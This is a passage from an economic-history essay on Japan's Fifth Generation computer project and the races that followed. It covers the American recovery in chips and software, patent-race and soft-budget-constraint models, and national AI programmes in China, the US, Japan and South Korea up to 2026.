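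In 1985 DRAM prices collapsed, and all but two of the American companies that sold memory chips to other companies left the market. Intel was one of those that left, and it concentrated on microprocessors. Japan's share of the world market for all chips then reached 52 percent, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. In the 1990s personal computers became the main source of demand for chips. Japanese firms missed that market, and their share eventually fell to less than half its peak.

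Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that luck mattered at least as much as strategy, and that American firms recovered mostly by using strengths they already had, while copying Japan helped little. In 1989 an expert commission at MIT had complained that the American chip industry was too "fragmented". The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu* summarises later research by Macher, Mowery and Hodges, who found that this fragmentation helped the recovery. With many small, specialised chip firms, the country was more likely to have one making the right product when demand changed.

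Japan's success in mainframes lost its value in a similar way. Fujitsu and Hitachi had learned to match IBM's machines just before cheaper computers built from microprocessors began taking over the work of mainframes. IBM, the leader they had caught up with, lost about $8 billion in 1993.

### Arora, Branstetter and Drev on software

Japanese chip makers lost sales because of the personal computer, but the decline in Japanese electronics went far beyond chips. In *Going Soft*, Arora, Branstetter and Drev argue that invention throughout the industry came to depend on software, which Japanese firms were worse at using.

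They first tested whether hardware inventions increasingly drew on software. A patent must list the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often hardware patents cited software patents, using US patents granted from 1983 to 2004. They adjusted for the rapid growth in software patents, which would have raised such citations anyway. After this adjustment, a hardware patent granted in 1996 was 1.85 times as likely to cite a given software patent as one granted in 1990, and one granted in 2003 was about 3.2 times as likely. Patents for Japanese inventions cited software much less often than other patents did.

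The researchers then compared 133 American and 77 Japanese companies. In simplified form, their main equation was:

log(patents) = a × log(research spending) + b × Japan + industry and period effects

"Japan" equals 1 for a Japanese company and 0 for an American one, so b measures how many more or fewer patents a Japanese company obtained than an American one with the same research budget. From 1983 to 1988, Japanese companies obtained about 70 percent more patents by this measure. From 2000 to 2004, they obtained about 20 percent fewer.

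The pattern across industries is the strongest part of the study. Japanese companies improved relative to American ones in consumer and other electronics, where inventions used the least software, but fell behind in semiconductors and computer hardware, where inventions relied more on software. A weak Japanese economy or a strong yen would have hurt all these industries, and the strong yen should have hurt electronics most.

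Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in share prices. They estimated how much investors valued a company's accumulated research relative to its other assets. For American companies, this value was close to zero in the 1980s and clearly positive by the mid-to-late 1990s, while for Japanese companies it fell. When they also accounted for how much each company used software, the gap between the two countries disappeared, and in some periods reversed.

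The researchers found much the same pattern after removing companies backed by venture capital, then patents connected with universities, then owners of major technical standards. They had excluded packaged software companies from the start, so Microsoft's success cannot explain the results. It remains possible that American companies simply became more inclined to patent, although weighting patents by later citations gave similar results, and the evidence from share prices doesn't rely on patent counts.

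Two explanations for Japan's weakness in software remained. Japanese managers may have failed to see its importance, or their companies may have been unable to hire enough programmers. If managers were the problem, the companies' American laboratories should have neglected software too. But software made up 24 percent of the patents that Japanese companies obtained for inventions made in the United States, compared with 6 percent for inventions made in Japan. American companies' share at home was about 17 percent.

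This evidence favours the shortage of programmers as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the managers' attitudes as a cause. Managers may have left software to their American staff because they considered it secondary at home. The shortage is well supported. In 1995 about 68 percent more new computing graduates and skilled immigrants entered the American workforce than the Japanese one, and by 2001 the American inflow was nearly three times as large. Temporary work visas accounted for most of the widening gap.

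### Incompatible computers in Japan

Another explanation is that early personal computers could not easily display the thousands of characters used in Japanese. Japanese makers added special hardware to display them, and their machines could not run one another's programs. NEC dominated the market in the 1980s. Software and game companies wrote mainly for its machines, which attracted more buyers and then more software.

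NEC benefited from this, but Japan as a whole may not have. A program written for NEC's computer had few customers abroad, while an American company could sell a single program to owners of compatible computers in many countries. In 1991 a group led by IBM Japan introduced DOS/V, an operating system that displayed Japanese on ordinary IBM-compatible machines without extra hardware. Other firms gained market share, and NEC's dominance ended. Unlike MITI's Sigma project, DOS/V gave Japanese users access to a huge stock of existing hardware.

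Arora and colleagues doubt that standards caused the wider decline, because their results hardly changed when they left out NEC. But that test shows only that NEC's own troubles did not produce the result. A divided home market could have held back every Japanese company by giving programmers less reason to write packages and students less reason to become programmers, so standards and the skills shortage may be parts of the same problem.

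### Ding on the spread of computing skills

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and which keep improving as they are used. He argues that a country gains a lasting economic lead more by spreading such a technology throughout its economy than by leading the industry that makes it. The spread depends, in his view, on how many people have the skills to adapt the technology. By this reasoning, Japan's strength in chips and consumer electronics threatened American leadership less than people believed in the 1980s.

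American computer science education fits this argument well up to about 1986. US universities awarded 89 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1966 and 42,000 in 1986. The number of departments in the United States and Canada that trained PhD students in computing rose from 6 in 1965 to 148 in 1995. Japanese universities were slower to treat software as a separate subject.

The evidence after 1986 is less clear. American bachelor's degrees in computer science fell to 25,000 by 1995, just as the industry was recovering. Earlier graduates were still working, and foreigners received about 40 percent of computer science PhDs in the 1980s and 1990s, so the supply of skills did not fall with the number of new graduates. Immigration policy may have contributed as much as education. A booming industry also attracts students and immigrants, so some of the skills were a result of American success.

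The governments that responded to Japan in the early 1980s compared plans for advanced computers. If Ding is right, differences in how many offices, banks and factories could use ordinary computers mattered more.

### Who paid for the research

The US government funded much of the American computer industry's early research. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that in 1950 the government spent three times as much on computer research and development as industry did. In 1963 it still paid for 35 percent of IBM's work on computers and half of Burroughs's. The government's share of all such spending in the country fell to 15 percent in 1979 and rose to about 20 percent by 1983, with new programmes and Reagan's military spending.

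Most of that total was development, which turns known ideas into products. Companies spent about seven dollars on development for every dollar they spent on research. Flamm put the government's share of research alone at about 40 percent. Federal funding for computer science research then grew from $180 million in 1976 to $960 million in 1995, at constant prices, and paid for about 70 percent of the research in universities.

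No single plan guided this spending. The Defense Department provided about 60 percent of the federal total and the National Science Foundation about 20 percent, and other agencies paid for work they needed. Researchers turned down by one agency could apply to another, which they could not do when a single committee had chosen the approach.

Much of the research led to products. Sun's workstation grew out of DARPA-funded research at Stanford, and Netscape's founders included the student who had co-written an earlier browser at a federally supported centre in Illinois. Speech recognition took longer than most companies would have waited. DARPA was funding it in the early 1970s, but a successful program for continuous speech on personal computers did not appear until 1997.

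A company may also have reasons to hold a technology back. IBM invented the relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but was slow to sell it because it would have competed with IBM's existing products. The National Science Foundation supported a rival version called Ingres at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers gave away its source code, and several of them started companies or took the idea to existing ones. By the late 1990s, American firms dominated a billion-dollar market for relational databases.

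Defenders of the commercial explanation can accept all this. Companies decided which research to turn into products, paid for factories and marketing, and lost their money when they chose badly. The National Research Council itself says that they "had to dedicate tremendous resources" to that work. The industry was commercially driven if the test is who can change the goal, since Sun did not have to ask DARPA before dropping a workstation that nobody bought.

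All five of the council's detailed case studies cover fields that received federal money, and the council admits that the choice of cases can shape the conclusions. It also says that history cannot show what would have happened without that money. Private firms might have reached some of the same results later, but they would have had less reason to pay for results that any competitor could copy.

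### American companies that made the same bet

Several American companies also built special computers for AI. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. came out of MIT's AI laboratory around 1980. They sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. For a few years these were the best machines for running Lisp. Then ordinary workstations, which were much cheaper, became fast enough to run it, and expert systems began to run on standard computers. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

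Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, originally designed its Connection Machine for AI, and DARPA helped laboratories buy it. Scientists turned out to be better customers, so the company moved towards numerical computing. In 1991 it announced a new model that used Sun's commercial processors, and a machine of that model topped the first TOP500 list in June 1993. The company filed for bankruptcy the next year, when military spending was falling.

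IBM worked even longer on superconducting computers, as De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues (2019) describe in *Cold numbers*. From 1964 to 1983 it tried to build circuits that would work close to absolute zero and run up to 100 times faster. Silicon was improving quickly, but physicists expected it to reach its limits soon. IBM gave up after silicon kept improving. Two years earlier, MITI had started its own supercomputer project, which included the same kind of circuit.

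Private investors were not obviously quicker to abandon a losing design. IBM's project lasted 19 years, Symbolics about 13 and Thinking Machines 11, while ICOT lasted 13. Public money helped prolong some of the American efforts, so the comparison is imperfect. The American industry's greater advantage was that these companies were a small part of it. Other firms were already selling the machines that replaced theirs, and no national goal depended on the success of Symbolics' design.

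### The fairness of the comparison

The Fifth Generation project was tiny compared with the whole American computer industry, so comparing their results is misleading. The Japanese firms that fell behind were also commercial companies. They spent far more on their own products than MITI spent on ICOT, and they missed the move to personal computers and packaged software through their own decisions. Their decline is little evidence of whether the Fifth Generation plan was a good one.

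The American recovery was also partly due to Japan's economic troubles. *America's Industrial Resurgence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Japan's severe economic problems in the 1990s weakened many of American companies' strongest competitors. These problems cannot explain why Japanese firms did worst where software mattered most, but they probably made the firms' losses larger.

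### How long commercial pressure lasted

Processor makers improved performance by more than 50 percent a year for 17 years, far longer than the three years or so in which governments were reacting to the Japanese announcement. Governments had only a plan to react to, while a company could measure the speed of a new chip that a rival was already selling, and it lost customers if it failed to respond.

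Single-processor performance grew more slowly after 2003 because chips were becoming too hot and engineers were running out of ways to make one processor carry out more instructions at once. In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-processor designs and began putting several processors on each chip. The Fifth Generation planners had been right that computers would need many processors, but for twenty years manufacturers could make computers faster more cheaply by improving single processors.

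In some products, commercial pressure ended much sooner because one company won. Microsoft improved Internet Explorer rapidly while competing with Netscape. After taking most of the market, it released version 6 in 2001 and did not release version 7 until 2006. Commercial pressure depends on a rival that customers might choose, and a successful company tries to get rid of such rivals.

These results don't show how long a purely private race would have lasted, because federal money supported American computing throughout. Japanese companies relied less on public research money and fell behind.

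## Economic models of races and of state-funded research

Microsoft reduced its efforts after it beat Netscape, which fits a pattern that economists described in the 1980s in models of firms racing for a patent. These models help explain how long competitive pressure lasts. Other economists later modelled funders that cannot bring themselves to stop a bad project, which helps explain why a ministry might keep funding the wrong machine.

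### Races without a leader

In the simplest models, several identical firms want the same invention. The winner gets a prize, which stands for the profits from the patent, and the others get nothing. Each firm chooses how much effort to put into research, and more effort costs more. Luck decides exactly when a firm succeeds, but effort shortens the expected wait:

expected wait = 1 / (total effort of all firms)

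a firm's chance of winning = its own effort / (total effort of all firms)

If two firms each put in an effort of 0.1 a year, the expected wait for the invention is five years. Adding a third such firm cuts the expected wait to three years and four months and lowers each firm's chance of winning from a half to a third.

An extra rival may also change how hard the others work. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that firms pay for all their research at the start. Another rival then makes each firm less likely to recover its money, so each does less research, although the total still rises. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed that firms pay as they go until one of them succeeds, and found that another rival makes each firm work harder. In their model, more rivals make staying in the race worth less, so each firm gains more from winning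 now and will spend more to do it.

Vickers (1985) pointed out in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that the two results conflict less than they seem to, because a firm can spend faster and still spend less in total when the race ends sooner. In a simple example based on his formulas, the prize is 1, future money is not discounted, and each firm's running cost is half the square of its effort. Adding a third firm to a race between two raises each firm's effort from 0.67 to 0.8, shortens the expected length of the race by 44 percent, and lowers each firm's expected total spending from 17 to 13 percent of the prize.

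Firms may race faster than is useful to anyone else. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that a firm values the whole patent, while a planner values only how much sooner the discovery comes than if it had been left to rivals. By the planner's standard, ICOT's custom processors were worth little, since commercial ones soon overtook them.

### Leads and leapfrogging

In both of these models, a firm that has been trying for five years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today, so no firm can be ahead. Vickers remarked that, properly speaking, they are not models of races.

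In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled patent races in which firms build up experience and the prize is too small for two firms to profit if both continue to the end. If the follower can never overtake, even a tiny head start decides the race. Both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is certain to be profitable. The follower would have to drop out then, so it does better to drop out at once.

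A follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. This can happen if it gets lucky at an intermediate stage of the research, or if it gains ground before the leader finds out. In the version with delayed news, a firm can take one step towards the invention in each period or, at more than twice the cost, two steps. It finds out only afterwards how many steps its rival took.

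Suppose the prize is worth 100, taking one step costs 5, and sprinting two steps costs 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would sprint, tie and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would drop out, and the leader could have saved money by taking a single step. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. The leader sprints 60 percent of the time, while the follower sprints 30 percent of the time and otherwise drops out. A follower one step further back would drop out immediately, and the leader would finish with a single step.

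Vickers and Christopher Harris studied races with several stages, each decided partly by luck. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes one of their models as a series of Lee and Wilde's contests. The table shows the efforts Vickers calculated for a three-stage race with a prize of 1.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 |
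| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Total effort is 1.33 when both firms have one stage left, but 0.24 when one firm has one stage left and the other has three. The leader eases off along with the follower. A follower with two stages left against the leader's one still wins about 20 percent of the time, so it has a reason to make some effort.

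One firm may also have more to gain from winning than its rival. It can be expected to work harder, and the rival may then hardly try, a response that *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) calls the discouragement effect. How much a leader's effort discourages its rivals also depends on whether they can use its results. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) names patent protection and the spread of knowledge among the conditions that decide this.

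### The race models and the historical record

The commercial record fits these models quite well. Processor makers stayed close together and kept up their effort, while most American makers of memory chips gave up once Japanese firms had pulled ahead and prices had collapsed. Vickers also modelled a series of patent races and found that one firm may become steadily more dominant if competition for customers is intense, whereas milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leader. The browser market followed the first pattern and processors the second, though it is hard to call competition in processors mild.

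The Fifth Generation project looks like an attempt to leapfrog. After years of following IBM, MITI had good reason to look for a new kind of machine where nobody yet had a lead.

The models also help explain how the American response began. Congress thought Japan was close, and it paid for more research. ICOT then published its work openly, which kept the models' "news delay" short and gave its rivals less to fear.

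The race models fit the later budgets badly. When DARPA turned from machine intelligence to numerical computing in the late 1980s, Japan's largest rival had in effect left the race. Under them, MITI should then have slowed down and spent less, but its spending kept rising because the plan called for a large prototype. Vickers and Harris had also found that a player who only wants to stop the other from winning has an advantage and may deter the other from competing. The United States was ahead in AI and mainly wanted to keep its lead, yet its programme did not deter Japan.

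More importantly, nobody won the prize. In patent-race models where the invention is certain to be possible and its value is fixed, a leader left without a rival still finishes the race. Here both governments gradually learned that the prize would take longer to reach than they had thought, and might be worth less. This can reduce the pressure to compete even when the rivals are level.

### Why a funder may not stop a bad project

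The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist firms expected the state to cover their losses, and called this a soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed how soft budget constraints can arise even when the funder cares only about profit.

In their model, a good project needs one unit of money and a poor one needs two. The funder cannot tell them apart until it has spent the first unit. Suppose a poor project returns 1.5 units once complete. It loses half a unit, so the funder would never knowingly start it. But once the first unit is spent, spending a second brings back 1.5, so finishing the project loses less than abandoning it. The project's manager can foresee this and will apply for the money even if the project is poor.

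Dividing the money between lenders can solve the problem. If the first lender has nothing left, the manager must go to another, which cannot see how well the first supervised the work. The first lender must then share the return, so it has less reason to supervise carefully. The expected return on the second unit may fall to, say, 0.9, so nobody will pay for it, and managers with poor projects do not apply. This works only if a cancelled project leaves its manager worse off. Researchers who gain training and a reputation from a project, as ICOT's did, may want to start it even if they expect it to be stopped.

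A government may find it even harder to stop a project. Maskin and Xu note in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (2001) that a government that values jobs as well as profit has more reason to keep a project going.

Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, applied the idea to new technology, where at first even the innovator does not know how much a project will cost. These invented numbers meet the conditions of their model:

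1. Research costs 2 units and shows the innovator, but not the funder, whether the project is cheap or expensive.
2. Development costs 4 more. A cheap project is then complete and has an expected return of 8, for a profit of 2.
3. An expensive project needs another 5 to get the same return, which makes a loss of 3.

It is best to drop an expensive project right after the research stage, at a loss of 2 units. But an innovator with a single state funder has no reason to admit at that point that the project is expensive, because once development is done the funder has already spent 6 units and will pay another 5 to get 8. An innovator with several independent funders expects them to refuse the extra money, and so stops early.

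A funder that cannot rely on stopping projects later has to use experts and committees to choose them carefully in advance. This takes time and rejects some promising ideas. Such screening works fairly well when the science is well understood but badly when the science is new. Qian and Xu use this difference to explain why centralised economies did much worse in computers than in nuclear technology or aerospace.

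The Soviet record supports only part of their explanation. The IBM 360's design was well understood by the time Soviet engineers copied it, so choosing it in advance should have worked. Weak competition and export controls better explain why the Soviet effort failed.

Some evidence for the theory comes from privately funded drug research. Guo, in a paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, found that drug companies that had more research alliances with small independent firms invented more new types of drug. But the companies may have formed more alliances because their research was already going well.

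### MITI as a funder

The three years of committee work before the Fifth Generation project were the kind of screening that Qian and Xu describe, applied to a technology that was still new. ICOT later replanned each stage but did not change the choice of special hardware.

But MITI did end the project, although many reviewers had asked it to keep ICOT going. The published end date and yearly budget negotiations seem to have given MITI some of the discipline that a single funder is supposed to lack. They made it easier to end the project on time than to change its direction halfway.

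Private owners can lack discipline too, as IBM's long work on superconducting computers suggests. Maskin and Xu describe Huang and Xu's argument that companies should share the financing of their riskiest research with independent investors, because a single owner finds it hard to stop funding it. If Huang and Xu are right, the number of independent funders matters more than whether the money is public.

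Dewatripont and Maskin also modelled a drawback of divided funding. In their model, some excellent projects are slow and look just like poor ones halfway through. Small lenders refuse to continue either kind, so capable managers choose quick projects with modest returns. The same economy could settle into this pattern or into one with large lenders and long projects, depending on what everyone expects. DARPA's long support for speech recognition is a good argument for having at least one patient funder.

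### A worked illustration

Qian and Xu (1992) argue in *Innovation and Financial Constraints* that central funders tend to start fewer projects in parallel, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

Suppose a government wants a new type of computer and knows of five approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of working. Developing one fully costs ten units. The first two units pay for a trial, which shows for certain whether the approach will work.

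The government could give one approach all ten units and have a 20 percent chance of success. Or it could try all five for two units each and spend eight more on one that shows promise. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so at least one works 67 percent of the time. The expected cost is 10 + 0.67 × 8, or about 15.4 units.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Expected cost | Cost per success |
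|---|---|---|---|
| One approach, with full funding | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Five independent approaches, tried together | 67% | 15.4 | 23 |
| The same five, tried one after another | 67% | 12.1 | 18 |
| The same five, all with full funding | 67% | 50 | 74 |
| Five approaches with a shared obstacle | 46% | 13.7 | 30 |
| Five approaches that all work or all fail | 20% | 11.6 | 58 |
| One approach, chosen with a 50% chance of working | 50% | 10 | 20 |

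Most of the saving comes from being able to stop. Trying the approaches one at a time costs less than trying them together, because the government can skip the remaining trials once one works. Trying them together mainly saves time, which a government is more likely to pay for if it fears a rival. An agency that cannot stop any of them would pay 50 units for the same chance of success. It might reasonably back a single approach instead, as Qian and Xu predict.

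The advantage shrinks if the approaches are likely to fail together. In the row with a shared obstacle, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody can overcome it. If somebody can, each approach has a 40 percent chance of working. Each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67 to 46 percent. If all five succeed or fail together, the extra trials waste money.

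ICOT's five Parallel Inference Machines were close to this last case. All ran KL1 on custom hardware, so progress in commercial processors undermined all five at once.

A planner who can choose well may need only one approach. In this example, a single approach costs less per success than five trials if it has more than about a 44 percent chance of working. Planners copying an IBM mainframe could hope for those odds, but nobody could have had the same confidence about an AI computer in 1981. ICOT would also have learned less from a small trial than the planner in the example does, because the trial could not have shown how fast commercial processors would be ten years later.

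### Knowing how strong a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds another team succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

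When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins and its safety depends on its lead over the second:

winner's safety = lead / enmity (but never more than 1)

With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 can win with a safety level of 0.8. If its lead is only 0.2, it has to cut its safety to 0.2, or the second team could profitably take more risk and overtake it. A close rival again makes teams compete harder, but here they do so by taking more risk.

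The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A higher maximum means that skill matters more than taking risks. In every row, teams are safest when they know neither team's capability, because a team that does not know it is weak, or that its rival is close, has less reason to take risks. More knowledge is usually worse, but in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

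Teams in the model can lack information but never hold false beliefs. Adding false beliefs is fairly simple when enmity is 1. A team that leads by 0.8 but thinks it leads by 0.2 will set its safety at 0.2. This raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 percent, even though the team would have won anyway. A leader that overestimates its lead will be more careful but may lose the race.

The American alarm of 1983 resembles the first mistake, though nobody expected an expert system to cause a catastrophe. The nearest equivalent to cutting safety was committing too early, as DARPA did with its robot vehicle. Better information later calmed the alarm, which is consistent with the model, in which knowledge is dangerous mainly when it shows that the rivals are close.

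The comparison fails on the question of who was mistaken, because the model treats each side as a single team with a single belief. On the American side, Kahn and Cooper, who designed the programme, did not believe in the threat they described to Congress.

### What the models leave out

The loser of a patent race gets nothing, but a country can gain prestige without winning the race, as Japan did among foreign scientists. A player rewarded for taking part has less reason to drop out when it falls behind or to slow down when its rivals leave. This may be partly why MITI went on to build its large machines.

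Race models also assume that whoever decides how much effort to make pays for it. DARPA's managers chose the projects and Congress paid, so the managers gained from a larger budget whether or not Japan was close. They could also keep most of the money by changing the goal, as they later did. The funding models fit this case better, because in them a project's manager benefits from continuing it. But they treat the funder as a single decision-maker and leave out the possibility that an agency may exaggerate a rival to get money from a legislature.

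The assumption that only one side can win the prize is weaker when the military wants the technology. A vehicle that could drive itself across open country would have been useful to the US Army even if Japan had built one first. Military demand can support research without a race, but it can also draw money away from it, as happened in 1986 when missile defence took priority.

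## State AI programmes and private developers since 2017

Since 2017 governments have again written national plans for AI and justified them by pointing to what their rivals might do. This time private companies were also investing heavily, and they soon had products to sell. The recent programmes therefore show how much a state plan matters when firms are already racing each other.

### China's plans

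China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the plan's goals and the industry sales expected from them.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Related industries (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the world's advanced countries | 150 | 1 |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | 400 | 5 |
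| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1,000 | 10 |

To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by 20 to 22 percent a year for a decade. The plan set no total for state spending.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and cited other countries' strategies as a reason to act. It acknowledged that China lacked original work in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Under its "Market-Dominant" principle, companies were to choose the technical approach, while the government handled planning, support and regulation.

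The plan's research topics ranged from swarm intelligence to brain-inspired computing. It called for systems with language understanding at their core but did not single out the large language models that later dominated the field. By Gaines's reasoning, the plan was safer than Japan's because it mostly committed the country to using AI and left open which kind of machine would provide it.

China's industry ministry followed with a more detailed three-year action plan with measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) reproduces. The "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 aimed to spread AI through the economy. In March 2026 the legislature passed a Five-Year Plan that promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled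 that five years earlier Chinese policymakers still saw themselves as catching up.

China's latest Five-Year Plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted sales of advanced chips to the country (DigiChina, *Forum*, 2026). Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sees a good deal of hype in the plan and warns that betting so heavily on AI does not guarantee success.

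China's results so far are strong. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. China had nearly caught up despite the chip controls, but it had not taken the overall lead it wants by 2030. China Daily (2025), an official newspaper, reports that China holds about 60 percent of the world's AI patents, but this is weaker evidence because patent counts are a poor guide to quality.

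It is hard to know how much of this the plans achieved. DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention in the winter of 2024–25, grew out of a private hedge fund. The companies Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba also build leading models, although Zhipu has taken money from local state funds. Their rivalry fits the finding that Chinese subsidies worked better where they preserved competition.

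Nobody outside the Chinese government can add up what it has spent on AI, because ministries, provinces, cities, state banks and the armed forces all fund it, often through cheap loans, tax relief or shares in investment funds. In January 2025, for example, state investors set up a national AI fund with registered capital of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That figure shows how much the fund may invest, but not how much it has paid out or how much private investors would have put in anyway.

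### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register, he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

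The mission mainly applies AI to research problems such as fusion power and enzyme design. The Department of Energy contributes its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data. According to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Volume 4* (2026), the department is also building a shared computing platform, and a consortium is working closely with leading companies to develop scientific AI models. The government is thus partly a customer of the private developers, and it is not trying to build a general-purpose model before they do.

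The executive order set no budget, as Scientific American noted at the time. Some of the sums announced since are firmer than others. Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, is the source for most of them.

| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Committed |
| From companies | $2.5 billion | Committed, partly as computing time and access to models |
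| Twelve larger research awards | $159 million | Awarded in October |
| New AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Requested, but both chambers of Congress refused |
| Genesis work in three offices, fiscal 2027 | Up to $468 million | Proposed in a Senate draft |

The administration asked for little new money. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) shows that the $1.2 billion would have come from unspent funds under an earlier infrastructure law, while the department's Office of Science would have lost $1.1 billion. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. Spending on science and the new offices together would have risen by 1 percent.

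According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. The budget request partly supports him because it drew on separate sources of money for the two offices, but it would still have shifted the department's priorities from other sciences towards AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that federal research funding as a whole was set to fall in 2027.

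By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects for the Genesis Mission. The first group, announced in July, drew on applications from all 50 states, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The twelve larger awards average about $13 million each. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists universities, national laboratories and a fusion company among the leaders of these projects. The programme spreads research grants over many subjects and has little in common with the concentrated effort of the Manhattan Project. It is too early to know whether it has made scientists more productive.

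Gil told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding", and said Genesis was a decade-long effort that could not reach full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. Like MITI's officials in the 1980s, he has to secure funding for a long programme one year at a time.

### Japan and South Korea

MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, is again funding AI. It planned to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic AI development, including about ¥300 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development*. The first year's allocation is more than five times what the Fifth Generation project cost over eleven years.

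The expected recipient was a new company backed by SoftBank and more than ten other Japanese firms. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project* reports that the company would employ about 100 AI engineers, roughly as many people as worked at ICOT, and build the country's largest foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. SoftBank planned to spend another ¥2 trillion on data centres. If it does, private money will be twice the public money, whereas MITI paid the whole research budget in the 1980s.

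The government is also trying to be the buyer that the Fifth Generation project lacked. Japan's Digital Agency is testing models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks in its own offices. According to the agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, one aim is to create steady demand for Japanese AI through government purchasing. Civil servants who use the models every day can find faults in them, as US Navy officers did with their expert systems. But if the government feels obliged to buy Japanese, the developers will have less reason to match foreign models.

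Japan probably has enough computing power to train a capable model. Prabhakar and colleagues report that its public ABCI 3.0 system has 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. DeepSeek used a different kind of chip, but if the two were equally fast, ABCI 3.0 could do the same work in 19 days. This estimate excludes the experiments needed before the final run, which also require researchers who know what to try.

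South Korea organised its programme as a knockout contest. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build models that would perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones. The ministry set aside about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) and planned to review the teams every six months, keeping only two by 2027.

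In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver had used part of a Chinese model, which the ministry considered incompatible with building an independent model. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later took a vacant place.

This design matches the strategy that works best in the economic models, which is to fund several approaches and stop the weaker ones early. However, all the teams are building large language models, so they might all fail for the same reason, as ICOT's five machines did. The ministry also judges them against existing foreign products. Korea's programme is therefore an attempt to catch up with competitors that keep improving, much like Japan's attempts to match IBM.

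### Public and private spending

The largest private developers spend far more than any of these programmes. The table gives one year's figure for each, in dollars. The company figures are cash payments for property and equipment, taken from the companies' annual accounts.

| Spender | Year | $ billion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | About 130 | Paid |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | 91 | Paid |
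| Meta | 2025 | 70 | Paid |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 65 | Paid |
| South Korea, all government AI spending | 2026 | About 7 | Proposed |
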